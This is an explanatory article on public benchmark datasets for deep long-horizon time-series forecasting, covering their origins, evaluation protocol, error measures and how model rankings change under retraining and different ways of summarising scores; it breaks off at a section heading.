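# Open benchmark datasets in deep time-series forecasting: why they dominate and what comparisons on them show

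## How forecasting models are scored on public datasets

A *time series* is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or a country's weekly number of flu patients. Time-series forecasting predicts future values from past ones. Statistical methods for this go back at least to the 1950s. Over the past decade researchers have also applied deep neural networks to it, and most of their papers test on the same few public datasets. The papers' main evidence is a table of forecast errors, and they usually claim that the new model's errors are the lowest. Researchers compute each error by a fairly standard procedure, but small choices within it can change the result.

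### Series, windows and periods

Most of these datasets contain several series, called *channels*, measured at the same times. Each time of measurement is a *step*. A model receives the most recent values, the *lookback window*, and forecasts the values that follow. The number of steps it forecasts is the *horizon*. On hourly data, a model with a lookback window of 96 steps and a horizon of 192 receives four days of values and forecasts the next eight days.

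Older papers sometimes use "horizon" differently. In *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Chang and colleagues, 2017), a horizon of 24 means forecasting only the value 24 steps ahead, whereas in the long-horizon literature it means forecasting all of the next 24 values.

Researchers split each dataset into three consecutive periods. They fit the model's parameters on the *training period* and use the *validation period* to choose settings, such as the learning rate, and to decide when to stop training. They report errors only on the *test period*, which comes last. If the data were shuffled, a model could fill in a Tuesday from the Monday and Wednesday around it, but a real forecast has no later values to use.

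### The nine standard datasets

The standard long-horizon collection consists of nine datasets. It became widely used after *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) published the four Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) datasets and *Autoformer* (2021) reported results on all nine. Both papers proposed forecasting versions of the Transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. The name ETT refers to electrical transformers.

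| Dataset | What it records | Where | When | Interval | Channels | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and six power loads, one transformer per dataset | Two counties in China | July 2016 to June 2018 | 1 hour | 7 | 17,420 each |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same readings, more often | Two counties in China | July 2016 to June 2018 | 15 minutes | 7 | 69,680 each |
| Electricity | Electricity consumption of 321 clients | Portugal | 2012–2014 | 1 hour | 321 | 26,304 |
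| Traffic | Road occupancy, from 0 to 1, at 862 freeway sensors | San Francisco Bay Area | 2015–2016 | 1 hour | 862 | 17,544 |
| Weather | Air temperature, humidity and 19 other readings | Jena, Germany | 2020 | 10 minutes | 21 | 52,696 |
| Exchange | Exchange rates against the US dollar | Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland | 1990–2016 | 1 day | 8 | 7,588 |
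| Illness | Patients with influenza-like illness, as counts and as a share of all patients | United States | 2002–2021 | 1 week | 7 | 966 |

The channel and step counts come from the list in *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026). The list gives the interval of the ETTm sets as 5 minutes, a misprint for 15. At 15 minutes, the 69,680 steps cover 726 days, which matches the two years that Zhou and colleagues recorded; at 5 minutes, they would cover only 242 days. *Wavelet Mixture of Experts for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) has the same error in its table but the correct interval in its text.

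Papers report the datasets' dates less reliably than their sampling intervals. *Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline* (2025) places Traffic between July 2016 and 2018, whereas Lai and colleagues, who prepared the data, place it in 2015 and 2016. The length fits their dates, since 17,544 hours is 731 days, exactly the length of those two years, although they also describe the period as "48 months". Exchange has 7,588 rows, which is too few for every calendar day from 1990 to 2016 and too many for every weekday. Saqur and colleagues plot it as ending in 2010, as it would if the rows had been dated as consecutive days from January 1990. Wrong dates can matter because some models, including Informer, take time stamps as an input.

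The name "Weather" refers to two different datasets. In *Informer*, it is an hourly record from nearly 1,600 places in the United States between 2010 and 2013. *Autoformer* and its successors use data from a single station in Jena, so their Weather scores can't be compared with *Informer*'s.

Electricity, Traffic and Weather all have a strong daily rhythm, and the collection leaves out whole fields of forecasting, such as retail sales.

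### From forecasts to one score

The original split of ETTh1, for example, is 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. In practice each month is counted as 30 days, so the split is 8,640, 2,880 and 2,880 hourly steps. These add up to the 14,400 steps listed for ETTh1 in Nixtla's *Long-Horizon Original Datasets*, the documentation of a widely used forecasting library. The file contains 17,420 steps, so roughly the last four months are unused. The five datasets outside the ETT family use 70% of their steps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

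The researcher first standardises the data. For each channel, this means computing the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training period, then replacing every value $x$ in all three periods with

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

After standardization, a value of 1.5 means one and a half training standard deviations above the training mean. Oil temperature and power load are then on the same scale, so no channel dominates the average just because its units produce large numbers. Computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training period alone keeps information about the future out of the model's inputs.

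The model then forecasts the test period using a sliding window. It receives 96 hours of data and forecasts the next 96, then the window moves forward by one hour and the model forecasts again, until the test period ends. If the first lookback window may reach back into the validation period, the 2,880 test hours yield 2,785 windows. Each window has 96 forecast steps in seven channels, so the final score averages about 1.87 million individual errors. These errors are far from independent, since neighbouring windows share 95 of their 96 target hours.

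The researcher repeats this for horizons of 192, 336 and 720 steps and reports a score for each. Illness is too short for these horizons, so *Autoformer* used a 36-week lookback window and horizons of 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks. The protocol has barely changed since. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (July 2026) uses the same splits, standardisation and four standard horizons, with a lookback window of 96 steps.

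Horizons are counted in steps, so the length of a "long" forecast depends on the dataset. A 720-step forecast covers five days on Weather, thirty days on the hourly datasets, and 720 days of currency rates on Exchange.

The length of the lookback window can change a model's score without any change to its design. Zhou and colleagues tested this by forecasting only the oil temperature in ETTh1, at a horizon of 336 steps. When they lengthened Informer's input from 336 to 1,440 steps, its mean squared error fell 13%, from 0.249 to 0.216. A table that mixes results from different lookback windows therefore compares input lengths as well as models.

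The other is that some published code, which processes test windows in batches, discards the last batch if it is incomplete. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this "drop-last" problem, which makes the score depend on the batch size. With the 2,785 windows above, a batch size of 32 loses one window, while a batch size of 512 loses 225, all from the end of the test period if the windows are in time order. Switching the option off, as that paper did, fixes the problem.

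### Squared and absolute errors

Two averages fill most tables, the *mean squared error* (MSE) and the *mean absolute error* (MAE). For one channel in one window, they are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left(y_{T+i}-\hat{y}_{T+i}\right)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+i}-\hat{y}_{T+i}\right|,$$

where $T$ is the last step of the lookback window, $H$ is the horizon, $y$ is the actual value and $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. The published number is the mean of these over all channels and all windows.

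MSE squares each error, so large errors count for more than they do in MAE. Errors of 2 and 2 give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4, while errors of 1 and 3 give the same MAE but an MSE of 5. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) includes a sample results table for three unnamed methods from 2025. On ETTm1 at horizon 720, method A has the lower MSE (0.439 against 0.466) and method B the lower MAE (0.431 against 0.439). Which of the two a user should prefer depends on how harmful large errors are in their application, which the table doesn't show.

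On standardised data, always predicting the training mean would give an MSE of 1 if the test period had the same mean and spread as the training period. The two periods can differ greatly, however. *Autoformer* reports MSEs between 2.669 and 3.483 on Illness as the best results to date. With errors this far above 1, either the later flu seasons are quite unlike the earlier ones or the leading model did worse than always predicting the training mean.

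The square root of the MSE gives a typical error in standard deviations, which is easier to picture than the MSE itself. Saqur and colleagues list two results for ETTh1 at horizon 96: 0.375 for DLinear, a one-layer linear network from 2023, and 0.358 for a classical autoregression, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The roots are

$$\sqrt{0.375} \approx 0.612, \qquad \sqrt{0.358} \approx 0.598.$$

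So the typical errors differ by 0.014 standard deviations, or about 2%. The same gap looks twice as large in MSE, at 4.5%, because squaring roughly doubles small percentage differences. For a channel with a standard deviation of 10 units, 0.014 standard deviations would be 0.14 units. (That is only a rough translation, since the score pools seven channels, and some are harder to forecast than others.)

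Even the 2% gap between the two models needs careful interpretation, because scores for DLinear alone vary by more than that between runs. The same table lists two other DLinear scores for the same task, 0.379 and 0.397, from other groups' reruns.

### Naive forecasts and the scaled error

An MSE of 0.375 could be good for an erratic series but poor for a smooth, regular one, where low errors are easier to achieve. Readers can judge it by comparing it with the error of a *baseline*, a simpler or older method, on the same data.

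The simplest baseline is the *naive forecast*, which repeats the last observed value across the horizon. The *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the value from one season earlier. With a season of 24 hours, the forecast for eight o'clock tomorrow is the reading at eight o'clock today. Neither method needs training. Lai and colleagues plotted how strongly each series correlates with its own past, and found clear daily and weekly cycles in Traffic and Electricity but hardly any repeating pattern in Exchange. The seasonal naive forecast therefore suits Traffic and Electricity, and the plain naive forecast suits Exchange.

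The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) builds such a baseline into the score. It divides the model's mean absolute error by the error that a naive forecast made on the series' own past. In the form that Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, use,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{H}\displaystyle\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|},$$

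where $T$ is now the number of past values and $m$ is the length of the season, with $m = 1$ for a series without one.

For example, suppose the past values are 20, 22, 21, 24 and 22, with no season. The absolute changes from one step to the next are 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the denominator is their mean, 2. If a model then forecasts 24, 25 and 26, and the actual values are 23, 26 and 27, each forecast misses by 1. The numerator is therefore 1, and the MASE is 0.5.

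Whether a model's MASE is above or below 1 doesn't reliably show whether it beat the naive forecast over the same horizon. The denominator measures errors one step (or one season) ahead, while the numerator covers the whole horizon, and errors usually grow with distance. In this example, the naive forecast is 22 at all three steps and misses by 1, 4 and 5. Its mean error is 3.33 and its MASE is 1.67, so a model with a MASE of 1.2 would have beaten it comfortably.

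### Models for one series, for many, and for unseen ones

A forecasting model can be *local*, with separate parameters for each series, or *global*, with parameters shared across series. Lai and colleagues used both kinds in one paper. They trained a separate autoregressive baseline for each channel, 862 in all on Traffic, while their own network includes a linear part with the same coefficients for every channel. Sharing parameters helps most when individual series are short or noisy. Saqur and colleagues warn that it can also reduce accuracy on a series that is unlike the rest, and that averaging over many series hides the loss.

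A *foundation model* for forecasting is a large network that its developers pretrain on a great many series from many sources and that users then apply to new ones. TimesFM-3, which Google released on August 31, 2026, has about 330 million parameters and was pretrained on more than a trillion time points. A *zero-shot forecast* is one that such a model makes for a dataset on which it has not been trained or tuned, so the benchmark's training period is not used to fit the model. Ebrahim and colleagues ran TimesFM-3 zero-shot, giving it only the past values of each series, without even the length of the season. Comparing such forecasts with those of other models is fair only if the pretraining data did not include the test values.

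Benchmarks for foundation models tend to score them relative to a baseline instead of on standardised data. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of 50 datasets, divides a model's MASE on each task by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season. This removes the problem with the value 1 described above. The benchmark then combines the ratios with a geometric mean, so a model with half the baseline's error on one task and double on another scores 1, the same as the baseline. An arithmetic mean would give 1.25. The best model in the *It's TIME* results, Chronos-2, scores 0.662, so its error is on average about 34% below the baseline's. TimesFM 2.5, an earlier relative of TimesFM-3, follows at 0.669.

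## Why researchers use the same public datasets

Different groups released the nine standard datasets for different purposes, and by about 2021 deep-learning researchers had settled on them as their common test. The files are free, small and easy to use, and researchers can compare a new score with many earlier ones. These advantages mostly make research easier, and they don't show whether the best-scoring model will forecast well on other data.

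### How the collection formed

For decades, much of the shared test data came from competitions. In 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the first M competition, which compared methods on 1,001 series. M3 followed in 2000 and M4 in 2018. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021), in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, list the contents of all three, mainly economic, business and demographic series. Deep-learning researchers later moved to far fewer and far longer series:

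| Collection | Year | Series | Steps in the longest series | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | 150 | 6–18 |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | 144 | 6–18 |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | 9,933 | 6–48 |
| Files of Lai and colleagues | 2017 | 1,328 | 52,560 | 3–24 |
| Nine standard datasets | 2021 | 1,247 | 69,680 | 96–720 (Illness 24–60) |

The older series are too short for the long-horizon task. A model with a lookback window of 96 steps and a horizon of 720 needs 816 consecutive values to make and score a single forecast, and every series in M1 and M3 is less than a fifth that long. M4 contains some long series, but 95% of its series are yearly, quarterly or monthly. The M series are also mostly unrelated to one another, which limits their use for testing global models, as Godahewa and colleagues point out.

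To test their neural network, LSTNet, Lai and colleagues prepared four longer datasets in 2017, called Traffic, Electricity, Exchange and Solar. Solar records the output of 137 solar plants in Alabama. They published the prepared files along with the raw data, so later researchers could skip the preparation. Researchers who used the prepared files also accepted the choices Lai and colleagues had made, such as converting 15-minute electricity readings to hourly ones. For *Informer*, Zhou and colleagues made a different version from the same electricity records, covering two years instead of three. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) found these records under the name "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third.

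Zhou and colleagues also collected the ETT data themselves, specifically for long-horizon forecasting. In 2021 *Autoformer* combined the ETT sets with all of Lai's four datasets except Solar, and added Weather and Illness. The now standard horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps also date from 2021. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto credit them to *Informer*, but *Informer* reports results at 24, 48, 168, 336 and 720 steps for most hourly datasets.

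The Monash archive of Godahewa and colleagues, which appeared the same year, was a broader alternative. Its 26 datasets, eight from competitions and three from Lai's files, covered tourism, banking, sales and health as well as energy and transport. It came with code for loading the data and with published scores for a set of baselines, but deep-learning researchers mostly adopted Autoformer's collection.

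Software probably explains part of that choice. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2024) reports that the Monash evaluation code was built for statistical methods and could not support deep-learning ones. The Time-Series-Library (TSLib), a public code collection from the group behind Autoformer, offered data loaders, implementations of many neural networks and a leaderboard of the best models, but it could not evaluate statistical methods. A researcher could therefore add a new neural network to TSLib and test it on Autoformer's datasets with little extra work. *TFB* describes TSLib's multivariate datasets as the most used.

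Researchers still use these datasets. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (June 2026) tests on all nine except Illness. *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) uses seven of the nine, plus Solar and four more traffic datasets.

### How concentrated machine learning is

The best counts of dataset use cover machine learning as a whole. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed 26,691 papers in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of research papers and the datasets they use. They sorted the papers by task, such as face recognition, and measured how unequally the papers in each task used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, and the $n$ datasets have $\bar{x}$ uses on average,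 then with the correction for small samples it is

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. Five datasets with 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 uses would give that value. After controlling for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the rise was weaker in language tasks.

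*DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used any public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Forecasting researchers are thus behaving much like researchers in other fields, so explanations that apply only to time series can't fully account for why they use the same datasets.

### Why the files stay in use

A major reason forecasting researchers use the same public datasets is that much of the data organisations forecast every day, such as a retailer's sales of each product, is commercially confidential. Koch and colleagues give medical records and the logs of self-driving cars as examples of data that only a few institutions can obtain. Public bodies have less reason for secrecy, and several of the standard datasets come from them: Traffic from California's transport department, Weather from a Max Planck institute,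 and Illness from the US health authorities. The data available to researchers therefore depends partly on who is willing to publish it, which has little to do with which forecasts matter most.

The nine datasets are also small, with about 26 million values in total, or roughly 100 megabytes at four bytes each. Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. A doctoral student can do the same without negotiating for data or renting a cluster.

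Existing code already handles much of the remaining work. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks* describes three recent codebases whose data loaders all contain the standard splits. Researchers copy these splits exactly, including the rounding. Both the June paper and the October one list a training period of 18,412 hours for Electricity, which is 70 per cent of its 26,304 hours (18,412.8) rounded down. Lai and colleagues had split the same file 60/20/20, so the current split is a later convention that spread with later code.

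Fixed splits let researchers copy published scores instead of rerunning old models, which saves a lot of computing. Running ten baselines on nine datasets with four horizons each would take 360 training runs, and more if the researcher repeated each run to see how much the scores vary. Copied scores can be fairly compared with new ones only if the old and new models had the same lookback window and the same treatment of incomplete batches.

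Peer review also encourages researchers to report the standard table of results. According to Saqur and colleagues, leading conferences have accepted forecasting papers largely on the basis of small reductions in MSE on these nine datasets. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe the tables as unofficial leaderboards that influence which models other researchers cite and adopt. If a paper reports results only on an unfamiliar dataset, reviewers cannot compare them with earlier results and may suspect that the researchers chose the dataset because their model does well on it. That suspicion is reasonable, so even researchers who think the standard datasets are poor have reason to include them.

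These causes reinforce one another. Every paper that uses the standard datasets adds scores that later papers can copy, which makes those datasets more attractive. Koch and colleagues call this a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks become more successful. A new dataset, even a better one, has no published scores to copy, so researchers have less reason to use it.

### The common task framework

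Shared tests have a longer history in machine learning, and the statistician David Donoho gives them much of the credit for its success. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he describes the *common task framework*, a term from the linguist Mark Liberman. It consists of a public training dataset, competitors who all try to predict the same thing from it, and a referee. The referee runs each submitted model on a test dataset that the competitors never see and reports the score.

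Donoho traces the framework to a crisis in machine translation. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the field for the US government and concluded that impressive theories had obscured how poor the translations were. His verdict nearly ended American funding for decades. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding translation research again, but under the new rules, which had a separate agency keep the test data and do the scoring. A funder could then see whether a system worked without judging the theory behind it.

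According to Liberman, error rates in many such tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data, and most of the progress comes from many small improvements. On this account, tiny gains are normal in a healthy field. They are also expected on a dataset where error rates are already near the floor, because even a much better method could gain little.

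Long-horizon forecasting has the first two parts of the framework but lacks the referee. Researchers download the test period in the same file as the training period and compute their own scores. Only discipline stops them from looking at the test score while choosing settings. Thousands of people also reuse the same test period, which causes separate problems.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) later gave a looser account, which does not require a hidden test set and fits forecasting better. He attributes fast progress to shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and "challenges", each with a public dataset, an agreed measure of error, competitors and a leaderboard. The nine datasets and TSLib are a nearly ideal example of this approach.

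His evidence that these practices are linked to progress is that fields that adopted them, such as computer vision and speech recognition, advanced quickly. The practices may explain only part of that progress, because a task with clear answers and plentiful data is easier to turn into a challenge and probably also easier to make progress on.

### What open data makes possible

If two groups test their models on different private datasets, nobody can know whether the lower error came from a better model or easier data. A shared dataset with a fixed split rules out easier data as the explanation. Other researchers can inspect and change the remaining differences, such as tuning and lookback windows.

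When a paper's complete code and data are online, researchers can also rerun its experiments within minutes and start modifying them. Under the older practice, authors shared some of their code and described the rest in the paper. Donoho recalls that anyone trying to reproduce such work kept running into undocumented steps, and that experienced researchers came to distrust one another's results.

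Public datasets also widen access to research. Koch and colleagues note that a shared benchmark lets wealthy institutions bear the cost of preparing data while everyone else uses it. In forecasting, this allows a small university group to challenge a large company's result. If only private data counted as serious evidence, only companies with millions of customers could produce it, and few outsiders could check what they reported.

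Perhaps the strongest argument for open data is that it lets critics catch mistakes. In 2022, researchers used the standard datasets to show that one-layer linear models could beat the elaborate Transformers then considered the best. They could do this only because the Transformers' published results were on data that anyone could download.

The "drop-last" problem is a more technical example. Qiu and colleagues tested three published models on ETTh2 at a horizon of 336, with the code set to discard the last incomplete batch of test windows. They changed nothing but the batch size:

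| Batch size | Windows discarded (of 2,545) | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

The numbers of discarded windows follow from the 2,880 test hours and the horizon. The error of PatchTST, a Transformer from 2022, fell by 17% although its forecasts had not improved. FEDformer, an older Transformer, ranked above PatchTST when every window counted but below it when the code discarded 49 of them. Readers could not have discovered this from a paper that gave only final scores on private data.

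### Convenience and evidence

Most of the reasons for using the nine datasets would apply even if the data were poor. A dataset can be free, small and familiar to reviewers and still have nothing in common with the series that a hospital or a retailer needs to forecast. Koch and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general. They argue that researchers gain scientific credibility by competing on a widely recognised dataset even when a more specific one would suit the question better, and that readers can easily mistake this social credibility for evidence.

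The evidence is stronger because the series are real measurements, the test period comes after the training period, as it does in practice, and the shared split makes comparisons fairer. These properties support a claim such as "model A had a lower error than model B on these series in this period". To claim that A is the better forecaster, researchers also need a reason to think that other series resemble these.

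A power company that wants to forecast transformer temperatures has reason to take the ETT results seriously, at least if its transformers and climate are similar to those in the two Chinese counties where the data were collected. The benchmark results are much less useful to a supermarket chain, because none of the nine datasets records sales.

Many fields face this mismatch between data and purpose. In more than half of the tasks that Koch and colleagues studied, at least 57.8% of papers' dataset choices were datasets created for a different task. They don't regard this as wrong in itself, and they argue that some concentration is healthy because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to learn what it measures. The nine datasets would be better evidence if researchers showed that rankings on them predict rankings on other datasets, which their popularity doesn't establish.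 Researchers have since assembled broader collections, including TFB with its 25 multivariate datasets, partly to test whether they do.

### Competitions with hidden test data

In forecasting competitions, the organisers rather than the entrants score the forecasts. They publish the past of each series, withhold the most recent part and ask entrants to forecast it, so entrants can't tune their models to the withheld values. In M4 the organisers withheld six years from each yearly series, 18 months from each monthly one and 48 hours from each hourly one, about 1.28 million values across all the series. The organisers of M5, which used Walmart's sales data and finished in 2020, also scored entries on unpublished values, as did those of the forecasting contests on Kaggle, a commercial competition website.

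M4 also tested methods on many more series than the standard datasets do, scoring one forecast for each of 100,000 series. The usual ETTh1 score at a horizon of 96 averages 2,785 overlapping forecasts for the same seven channels, all within four months. A method could do well on ETTh1 by suiting one electricity transformer in one season, whereas to do well in M4 it had to handle a wide variety of series, though most were short.

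Even so, the values that M4 withheld already existed, so an entrant might in principle have found some of them elsewhere. The latest competition, M6, prevented this by asking for forecasts of financial assets whose future prices nobody yet knew. Meyer and colleagues note that this avoided historical test data altogether. The drawback is that the organisers can score a forecast only after the period it covers has passed.

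Competitions have influenced the field despite being rare. Godahewa and colleagues point out that the winners of both M4 and M5 used global models, which helped change the long-standing practice of modelling each series separately. The M4 winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values more weight.

Forecasting competitions have not replaced open datasets, mainly because they don't fit the way researchers work. There have been only six M competitions since 1982, while the major machine-learning conferences take place every year. Researchers need a test that is available whenever they finish a model, and they will probably want to run it hundreds of times during development. A competition also needs an organiser, unpublished data and often prize money.

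Winning also doesn't always show why a method works. Donoho warns that when the leading entries are close, a set of arbitrary adjustments can win by chance, and that if entrants keep their code private, nobody else can find out whether this happened. His example of private code is Netflix's million-dollar contest to improve its film recommendations. Netflix never implemented the winning algorithm, as Donoho notes in a footnote to his 2017 claim that a winning model is "essentially ready for immediate deployment".

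Finally, organisers can hide a competition's test data only once. They tend to release it afterwards because researchers need it to build on the results. Anyone can now download the complete M1, M3 and M4 data, including the test values, from the Monash archive.

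## How firmly a benchmark table can rank models

Forecasting papers usually rank models by their average error across several datasets and horizons. If the ranking reflects real differences between the models, it should hold under small changes to the test, such as leaving out one dataset or tuning the older models more carefully. Several groups have made such changes, and a different model often came first.

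### Five leading models, retrained

In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retrained DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, the five models that then led the TSLib leaderboard. iTransformer is a Transformer that relates channels, rather than time steps, to one another. TimeMixer is a simpler network that combines patterns at several time scales, and TimeXer is a Transformer that relates both channels and stretches of time.

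In the papers that introduced them, PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5% of comparisons, TimeMixer in 93.8% and TimeXer in 85.7%. All three figures could be right, since each model was compared mostly with older ones. If they are, the newer models should still outperform the older ones when a single group retrains all of them in the same way.

Brigato and colleagues used 14 datasets. Seven came from the standard nine (all except Traffic and Illness), and the other seven were larger, including pedestrian counts, Australian rainfall and recordings of brain activity. For each model on each dataset, they ran an automatic search over up to 40 combinations of settings, including the lookback window, and kept the combination with the lowest validation error. They then trained the model with those settings three times from different random starting points. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

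The newer models did not perform better overall than the older ones. Each of the five models had the lowest average MSE on at least one dataset. DLinear, the oldest, and TimeXer, the most recent, each beat the other on seven of the 14 datasets.

A later version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models on 14 datasets, with about 5,000 networks trained during the searches, and reaches the same conclusion. The detailed scores below are from the 2025 version.

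### How one dataset decides an average

iTransformer seems to be the clear winner when scores are averaged over all 14 datasets. The first and last rows below are from the preprint, and the two middle rows are calculated from its scores for each dataset.

| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MSE, all 14 datasets | 0.797 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 2,408 | 0.712 |
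| Without MotorImagery | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 2,593 | 0.486 |
| Without MotorImagery and BeijingAir | 0.499 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 2,809 | 0.478 |
| Mean rank, all 14 datasets | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.93 |

MotorImagery contains 64 channels of brain activity. On this dataset iTransformer's MSE was 1.692 and PatchTST's was 3.775. Each dataset contributes a fourteenth of the average, so MotorImagery's contribution to the gap between the two models is

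$$\frac{3.775-1.692}{14}\approx 0.149.$$

The whole gap is 0.7382 − 0.5696 = 0.1686, so this one dataset accounts for 88% of it.

BeijingAir, an air-quality dataset, accounts for the other 12%, apparently because training was unstable. At horizon 96, PatchTST's three runs had a mean MSE of 1.667, but the best run scored 0.518, about the same as the other models, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. On the remaining 12 datasets, the two models' averages are nearly equal, at 0.4746 for PatchTST and 0.4752 for the other model.

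PatchTST had a lower error than iTransformer on eight of the 14 datasets, even though iTransformer's average error was 23% lower.

TimeMixer is a more extreme case. Its average MSE of 2,408 comes almost entirely from Exchange at horizon 336, where its three runs averaged 134,815 and the best scored 1.58. On most other datasets, TimeMixer was about as accurate as its rivals.

### Averages against ranks

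Brigato and colleagues recommend comparing ranks instead, because a rank limits the influence of any one dataset. This method ranks the five models from 1 (lowest error) to 5 on each dataset, then averages each model's ranks. TimeMixer can come no lower than fifth on Exchange, however large its error there. Its mean rank is 3.00, the middle of the scale, while PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer tie at 2.93.

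Ranks have the disadvantage of ignoring the size of the differences. iTransformer's error on MotorImagery was less than half of PatchTST's, which would matter a great deal to someone forecasting similar signals. In the ranks, that difference counts no more than PatchTST's lead of 0.0006 on BenzeneConcentration.

*It's TIME* uses a geometric mean as a compromise. This averages the ratios between errors, so datasets with large errors don't dominate because of their scale, but a large ratio still counts for more than a small one. On Brigato and colleagues' scores, iTransformer's geometric mean MSE is 7% below PatchTST's. So in the same experiment, iTransformer beats PatchTST by 23% or 7%, ties with it when all five models are ranked together, or loses to it by eight datasets to six, depending on how the researcher summarises the scores.

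None of these summaries is the single correct one. Readers need the score for each dataset to judge them, and most papers in this field report those scores.

Researchers can also change a count of wins by deciding what to count as one comparison. In the paper that introduced iTransformer, the model had the lowest MSE in 33.3% of the separate comparisons. Its developers also averaged results over the horizons and over the four ETT datasets, which they considered similar, and the share rose to 71.4%. Treating near-duplicates as one dataset is reasonable, and probably better than counting them four times, but a researcher can choose between the two methods after seeing which makes the model look better.

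### Leaving out a horizon or a rival

Brigato and colleagues next took six of the standard datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather and Exchange) and removed one horizon at a time. They left out TimeMixer. Their averages are below, with a first row for all four horizons that follows from their full results:

| Horizon removed | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
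| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models come first. Most of the margins are tiny, so the changes in the order of the three Transformers aren't surprising. But DLinear, oddly, moves from a distant last place to a clear first when the horizon of 336 is removed.

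The change comes from the Exchange dataset, where DLinear's MSE was 2.210 at 336 days but only 0.568 at 720 days, while PatchTST scored 1.152 and 1.515. Removing the 336-day horizon therefore drops a result where DLinear did much worse than PatchTST and keeps one where it did much better. On the other five datasets, DLinear's average error over the same three horizons was still higher than PatchTST's (0.343 against 0.308). DLinear's good score at 720 days is also weak evidence, because the Exchange test period contains only about two separate stretches of that length.

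Brigato and colleagues make a similar mistake. They dispute a claim that linear models suit data without clear patterns, such as Exchange, partly because PatchTST beat DLinear on that dataset at a horizon of 96 days, with an error of 0.0953 against 0.0963. At 720 days, DLinear's error was little more than a third of PatchTST's, which would have supported the opposite conclusion.

A ranking also depends, more obviously, on which models are compared. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would have had the lowest average in the 14-dataset comparison. Brigato and colleagues found that the TimeXer paper left out TimeMixer, although it was already available. They also found that recent papers tend to leave out N-BEATS, an older neural network, even though it came second in TSLib's own comparison.

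Older statistical methods are missing even more often. When Qiu and colleagues added vector autoregression, which forecasts each channel as a weighted sum of the past values of all channels, it had the lowest error of six methods on a set of stock-market series, at 0.462 against 0.522 for the best neural network. Ordinary linear regression came first on a set of wind data. These results show that a model can rank first in a table simply because nobody entered a strong competitor. Simple methods don't always do well, though. On Illness, the same linear regression had an error of 4.856, against 0.835 for PatchTST.

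### Choosing the datasets

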